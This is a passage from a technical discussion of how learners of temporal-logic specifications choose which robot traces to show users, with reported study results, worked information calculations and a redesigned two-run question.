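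This keeps the learner from assigning 99.985% probability to something the user never thought about. The 20% is a guess, however, and the answers can't confirm it, because three "yes" answers in a row could come from either a firm opinion or a firm habit. To tell these apart, the learner has to ask something other than whether the trace is acceptable.

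## Choosing the trace and asking for the reason

A learner can ask a better question by showing a different trace. Most pairs of formulas have many separating traces, so the learner can choose one that the person is more likely to have a view on. It can also ask why the person answered as they did.

### Why learners show short traces

LtlTalk's solver minimises both the length of the trace and the number of true statements about the starting world. Gavran and colleagues wanted the user's decision to take no effort, and an uncluttered world helps with that. Roy and Huang use breadth-first search, which minimises only the length.

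People are less likely to misread short traces. If a person has an independent 2% chance of misreading each step, they will misread at least one step in about 6% of three-step traces and 45% of thirty-step traces.

But minimising these numbers also favours idle runs. A parcel waiting at the door counts as a true statement about the starting world, so the solver leaves it out unless the formulas need it. The user then sees a robot with nothing to do and has to guess whether "acceptable" means the robot broke no rule or did its job.

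Short traces also tend to be boundary cases. For F deliver and "deliver within ten steps", the shortest separating trace has its first delivery at step eleven. A user who thinks of ten as a rough figure may have no opinion about one extra step, but would firmly reject a first delivery at step forty. Both traces separate the formulas, but the longer one is more likely to get a useful answer. The learner needs the boundary case only when the formulas differ nowhere else, as with "within ten steps" and "within eleven steps", which differ only on runs whose first delivery comes at step eleven.

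Prasad and colleagues describe a similar problem with dates. The string 10-10-2012 may separate two patterns, but the user can't tell which number is the day. The string 22-04-2012 may separate fewer patterns, but the user can see that 22 is the day. PICK therefore also asks a language model to suggest examples and lets users edit the ones they see.

### A study of minimal examples

The best evidence on whether small examples help people comes from studies of model finders, programs that search for an example satisfying a specification or for a counterexample to a claim about it. An example is minimal if no other example consists of only some of its facts. *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (Danas, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) tested minimal examples on students in an upper-level logic course.

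The students had specified a garbage collector, a program that frees memory that nothing refers to any more. Theirs counted the references to each memory cell, so it never freed cells that referred to one another in a loop. They had to write a constraint that ruled out all such loops, using counterexamples from the model finder Alloy. One group saw only minimal counterexamples and the other saw only maximal ones, which contain as many facts as the size limit allows.

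| | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 35 | 25 |
| Went back to Alloy's ordinary output | 28 | 10 |
| Ruled out every loop | 3 | 2 |
| Ruled out only cells that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Proposed something irrelevant | 1 | 8 |

Many students said the output frustrated them. The smallest loop is a single cell that refers to itself, and Danas and colleagues think the minimal counterexamples drew attention to this case alone. The maximal counterexamples also contained longer loops, but they didn't solve the problem because the cells that referred to themselves stood out in the picture.

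Only 7 students remained in one group and 15 in the other, and they had chosen to stay, so the success rates can't show which kind of example is better. The students were also repairing a specification, which is harder than labelling a run. The study gives reason to doubt that the smallest example is automatically the clearest, but it doesn't show that people label short traces badly.

A second experiment in the same paper gave mixed results for short explanations. Students had to repair a specification that wrongly kept a cat out of a club. Of the 35 who saw a short explanation of the error, 6 chose an edit that broke another part of the specification. Only 1 of the 28 who saw a longer explanation did so, perhaps because the extra line made them consider the specification as a whole. But short explanations worked better when crowdworkers had to find the responsible rule in simpler specifications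 written in English. With short explanations, 54% of answers were correct instead of 18% on one specification, and 73% instead of 43% on the other.

The crowdworkers practised by classifying examples, much as a learner's user would. All of these examples were minimal, so the experiment couldn't compare them with larger ones. In an earlier thesis, *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, Danas (2016) tested minimal counterexamples on crowdworkers and found that they helped in some cases and did harm in others.

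### Which rival to compare first

Before it looks for a trace, the learner has to decide which formula to compare with its hypothesis. Roy and Huang tested four orders:

- smallest formula first;
- closest first, where distance is the share of 200 random traces on which the two formulas disagree;
- farthest first;
- even split, which starts with the rival whose separating trace divides the remaining candidates most equally.

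They ran each order on 20 targets with unrestricted traces and 16 targets in simulated environments, five times per target. They used both the exhaustive learner and the early-stopping one, which compares only three rivals per round.

| Order | Successes with three rivals, any trace (of 100) | Successes with three rivals, environments (of 80) | Average labels with all rivals, any trace | Average labels with all rivals, environments |
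|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 92 | 40 | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Closest first | 64 | 40 | 15.9 | 12.2 |
| Farthest first | 100 | 41 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| Even split | 100 | 64 | 15.7 | 12.4 |

Closest first did badly because the closest rivals are often the same rule in different notation. For example, deliver ∨ F deliver means the same as F deliver, so the distance between them is zero. Three such rewritings can fill the shortlist, and the learner then stops even though rivals with different meanings remain. In the environments, equivalent formulas were so common that farthest first hardly helped. When the learner compared all rivals, every order succeeded in every run, and the average number of labels differed by at most 3% across orders.

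So the order matters a great deal if the learner stops early, but very little otherwise. These results can't show which order is best for people, because the simulated teacher answers every question equally well. The experiment also didn't compare short traces with longer, busier ones. The four orders change only the rival, and the learner always shows a shortest trace that separates the two formulas.

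Farthest first might suit people better, since formulas that often disagree are more likely to differ in a way the user has noticed. But distance only measures how often two formulas disagree, and a user may care a lot about something rare, such as a collision.

### Removing hypotheses or gaining information

Shah and colleagues' learner takes two surviving candidates and a few traces that separate them. It counts how many candidates each possible answer would leave, and looks for the label or comparison that leaves the fewest after the least helpful answer. It also weighs this against the effort each type of question takes. The count assumes that an answer either rules out a candidate or doesn't.

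A learner that works with probabilities can apply the same idea by multiplying each candidate's weight by the probability of the answer under that candidate, and counting the weight lost as the amount the answer removes. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues' method for robot trajectories is of this kind. But an answer can remove a lot of weight without favouring any candidate.

Suppose the learner gives F room1 a probability of 0.7 and F room2 a probability of 0.3. It must show two traces and ask which is better. If exactly one of them satisfies the user's rule, the user picks that one 90% of the time. Otherwise the user flips a coin. The learner can choose between two pairs:

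- In the first pair, the robot goes to room 1 in one trace and to room 2 in the other. If the user picks room 1, the remaining weight is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the answer removes 0.34. Picking room 2 removes 0.66.
- In the second pair, the robot goes to room 1 in both traces, but arrives one step later in one of them. Both formulas predict a coin flip, so either answer removes exactly half of the weight.

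| Pair | Weight removed by the less helpful answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| {room1} and {room2} | 0.34 | 0.46 bit |
| {room1} and {};{room1} | 0.50 | 0 |

A learner that maximises the weight removed in the worst case picks the second pair, which is useless. Both candidates lose half of their weight, so after rescaling they are back at 0.7 and 0.3. A learner that maximises expected information, I(A; C), picks the first pair. (A learner that counts deletions also avoids the second pair, because neither answer would delete anything.)

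Expected information can also change the choice between single traces. Suppose four formulas are equally likely:

| Formula | {} | {pickup};{deliver};{pickup} |
|---|---|---|
| G(pickup → F deliver) | accept | reject |
| G(pickup → F X deliver) | accept | reject |
| F deliver | reject | accept |
| F(pickup ∧ F deliver) | reject | accept |

Both traces split the candidates evenly, so a perfect answer to either one gives 1 bit of information. Roy and Huang's even-split order uses only the first separating trace it finds for each rival, so it picks {} if it doesn't allow the trace with no steps.

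We can model the person by assuming, as in the earlier calculation for idle runs, that users who want either of the last two rules always reject {}, while users who want either of the first two accept it only half the time. An answer about {} then gives 0.31 bit. If people misjudge the longer trace 10% of the time, whichever rule they want, an answer about that trace gives 0.53 bit. The longer trace remains the better choice as long as people misjudge it less than about 18% of the time.

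The main weakness of the method is that these error rates are invented. A learner could estimate them by recording how often users press "no opinion" or change their answers on idle runs, long runs and runs with irrelevant details. It would need many users, since one person gives only a dozen or so labels per rule.

Prasad and colleagues decided not to maximise information in PICK. They doubt that an optimal question works much better in practice than a good one when people misjudge examples and are sometimes unsure. Finding the best question can also take long enough to interrupt the user, so PICK limits its search to about a second. The first objection applies mainly to methods that assume perfect answers, because a realistic H(A | C) already lowers the score of a question that people answer badly.

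They also describe APEL, a system that does choose questions by expected information. It turns English into database queries and asks people which results are right. Its users struggled to judge some results even with small databases, especially when judging them required a lot of calculation. To avoid such questions, a learner needs a model of how hard each question is for people.

### Asking what is wrong

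A label marks a trace as unacceptable without giving the reason. Roy and Huang's learner can prompt the user for the reason at two levels. At the first, the user answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each kind of problem applies. At the second, the user describes the requirement.

| Problem | Follow-up question | Possible answer about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Undesired event | What should not happen, and when? | It should never hit a wall. |
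| Missing event | What is missing, and when should it happen? | Every parcel it picks up needs a delivery. |
| Wrong order | Which events, and in what order? | It should pick up the parcel before delivering it. |
| Unfinished task | Which task, and what would finish it? | It still has to deliver the second parcel. |
| Wrong amount of repetition | Which event should happen more or less often? | It should keep returning to its dock. |

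The first-level answer points to a family of formulas; for example, "something is missing" suggests F deliver or G(pickup → F deliver). If the learner uses this answer for pruning, it searches that family first. The second-level answer becomes a formula *h* that every acceptable trace should satisfy. The learner then starts with candidates that reject every short trace that *h* rejects.

Correct hints reduced the number of labels when the learner compared all rivals:

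| Hint used for pruning | Any trace | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of problem | 16.2 → 14.6 | 12.5 → 10.5 |
| Described requirement | 16.0 → 14.1 | 13.7 → 11.9 |
| Both | 16.0 → 14.0 | 13.7 → 11.9 |

The last two rows cover only the targets for which the simulated teacher could describe a suitable requirement, so they start from different averages. Once the learner had that description, also knowing the kind of problem saved almost nothing.

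The first ten labels on unrestricted traces come from the initial sample. Excluding those, knowing the kind of problem cut the learner's questions from an average of 6.2 to 4.6. Only 10 of the 20 targets matched one of the five kinds, and the teacher answered "unsure" for the rest. If the hint saved no labels on those, it saved an average of about 3.2 on each target that matched.

The counts leave out the answers about reasons, so whether this saves effort depends on how hard the questions are. Going through five kinds of problem could easily take longer than labelling three short traces. Writing a sentence to save about two labels seems even less worthwhile, unless the user was going to describe the task anyway.

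The sentence also needs translating into a formula. Roy and Huang assume the translation is correct and don't test it. Suppose the user says "it should pick up the parcel and then deliver it", and means G(pickup → F deliver). A language model could reasonably translate this as F(pickup ∧ F deliver), which requires at least one pickup and so rejects the idle run {}. Pruning would then exclude the user's actual rule. This risk is serious, because the trained people in the earlier LTL studies wrote a correct formula for such sentences less than half the time.

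The learner can check the translation by showing the user a trace that *h* rejects and asking whether it could ever be acceptable. If the user accepts it, the translation was wrong. This check uses one of the two labels that the hint was supposed to save. Using the hint only for ranking is safer, but it hardly reduced the number of labels. Ranking with the hint did help the learner that compared only three rivals succeed in 64 of 80 environment runs instead of 40.

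Reasons may be more useful for detecting bad questions than for reducing the number of labels needed. If a user rejects both room traces and says that something undesired happened, the learner can look for a missing rule about collisions. If they reject an unfinished clip and say that a task is incomplete, the learner should extend the clip before it deletes anything. If they reject a trace with the lamp on but answer "no" to all five kinds of problem, the rejection may have been arbitrary.

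Roy and Huang's experiments don't test this use. When the learner used hints for pruning, it requested them before it had any candidates, and the simulated teacher answered by checking the target formula. A real user could also invent a reason for an arbitrary click. Someone who rejected the lamp trace on a whim might say that the lamp should be off, and the learner would treat this as a rule. The five questions also don't help much when a user accepts everything they don't care about, because the questions are only about what is wrong.

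### One question, redesigned

Suppose the learner has to choose between G(pickup → F deliver) and F deliver. It searches for the shortest trace that separates them, finds the idle run {}, and asks the user "Is this acceptable?", with only "yes" and "no" as answers. Several of the failures could occur at once, because the user may want both rules, the idle run satisfies the first one vacuously, and the screen doesn't show whether the run is over.

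A better question shows two complete runs side by side:

- Run A is {pickup};{deliver};{pickup};{};{}. The robot delivers the first parcel and keeps the second.
- Run B is {pickup};{deliver};{pickup};{deliver};{}. The robot delivers both.

The screen says that each run ends after the fifth step and that nothing happens afterwards. For each run, the user can answer "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "no opinion".

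Both runs satisfy F deliver, but only run B satisfies G(pickup → F deliver). Run A therefore separates the formulas. Run B is a check, because a user who means either formula should accept it.

| Run A | Run B | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| unacceptable | acceptable | Deletes F deliver |
| acceptable | acceptable | Deletes G(pickup → F deliver) |
| unacceptable | unacceptable | Asks what is wrong with run B and looks for new formulas |
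| acceptable | unacceptable | Asks the user to check both answers, then looks for new formulas |
| no opinion | acceptable | Keeps both formulas and records the difference as undecided |

This design deals with each of the four failures:

- If both runs are unacceptable, the user can say so, and the learner doesn't treat the answer as support for either formula.
- The lamp, the horn and the fan stay off in both runs, and there are no collisions. The only difference is the second delivery, and a user who doesn't care about it can press "no opinion".
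- The robot picks up parcels in both runs, so the rule about pickups applies. In run B, both parts of that rule affect the verdict, thanks to the empty last step.
- The user sees the whole of both runs, and the learner evaluates its formulas on exactly those steps.

The pair also follows the advice on contrasting examples more closely than PICK does. These two runs differ only at step four, whereas Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can't guarantee that its two examples differ in one shared feature. They also cite *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) on the benefits of showing people negative examples. Run A is a negative example for a user who wants every parcel delivered.

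This is more work for the user, who reads ten steps instead of one and gives two labels instead of one, sometimes followed by a reason. If the learner did this for all of the 6.2 questions it needs on average after the initial sample, it would collect about 12 labels, similar to the number PICK's participants gave for the harder rules. The learner also has to search for longer traces that meet extra conditions, and for some pairs of formulas no such trace exists.

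In return, the answers should be more reliable. With the invented error rates above, a learner that deletes formulas would delete the correct one 25% of the time after asking about {}, and 10% of the time after asking about run A. But an answer about run A gives only about 1.7 times as much information, so if that question takes twice as long, asking about {} still yields more information per minute, provided that the learner correctly models the ambiguity of the idle run.

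With the redesigned question, the company that wants both rules will reject run A and accept run B. The learner then correctly deletes F deliver, but it still has to ask separately, in words, whether the robot may do nothing.
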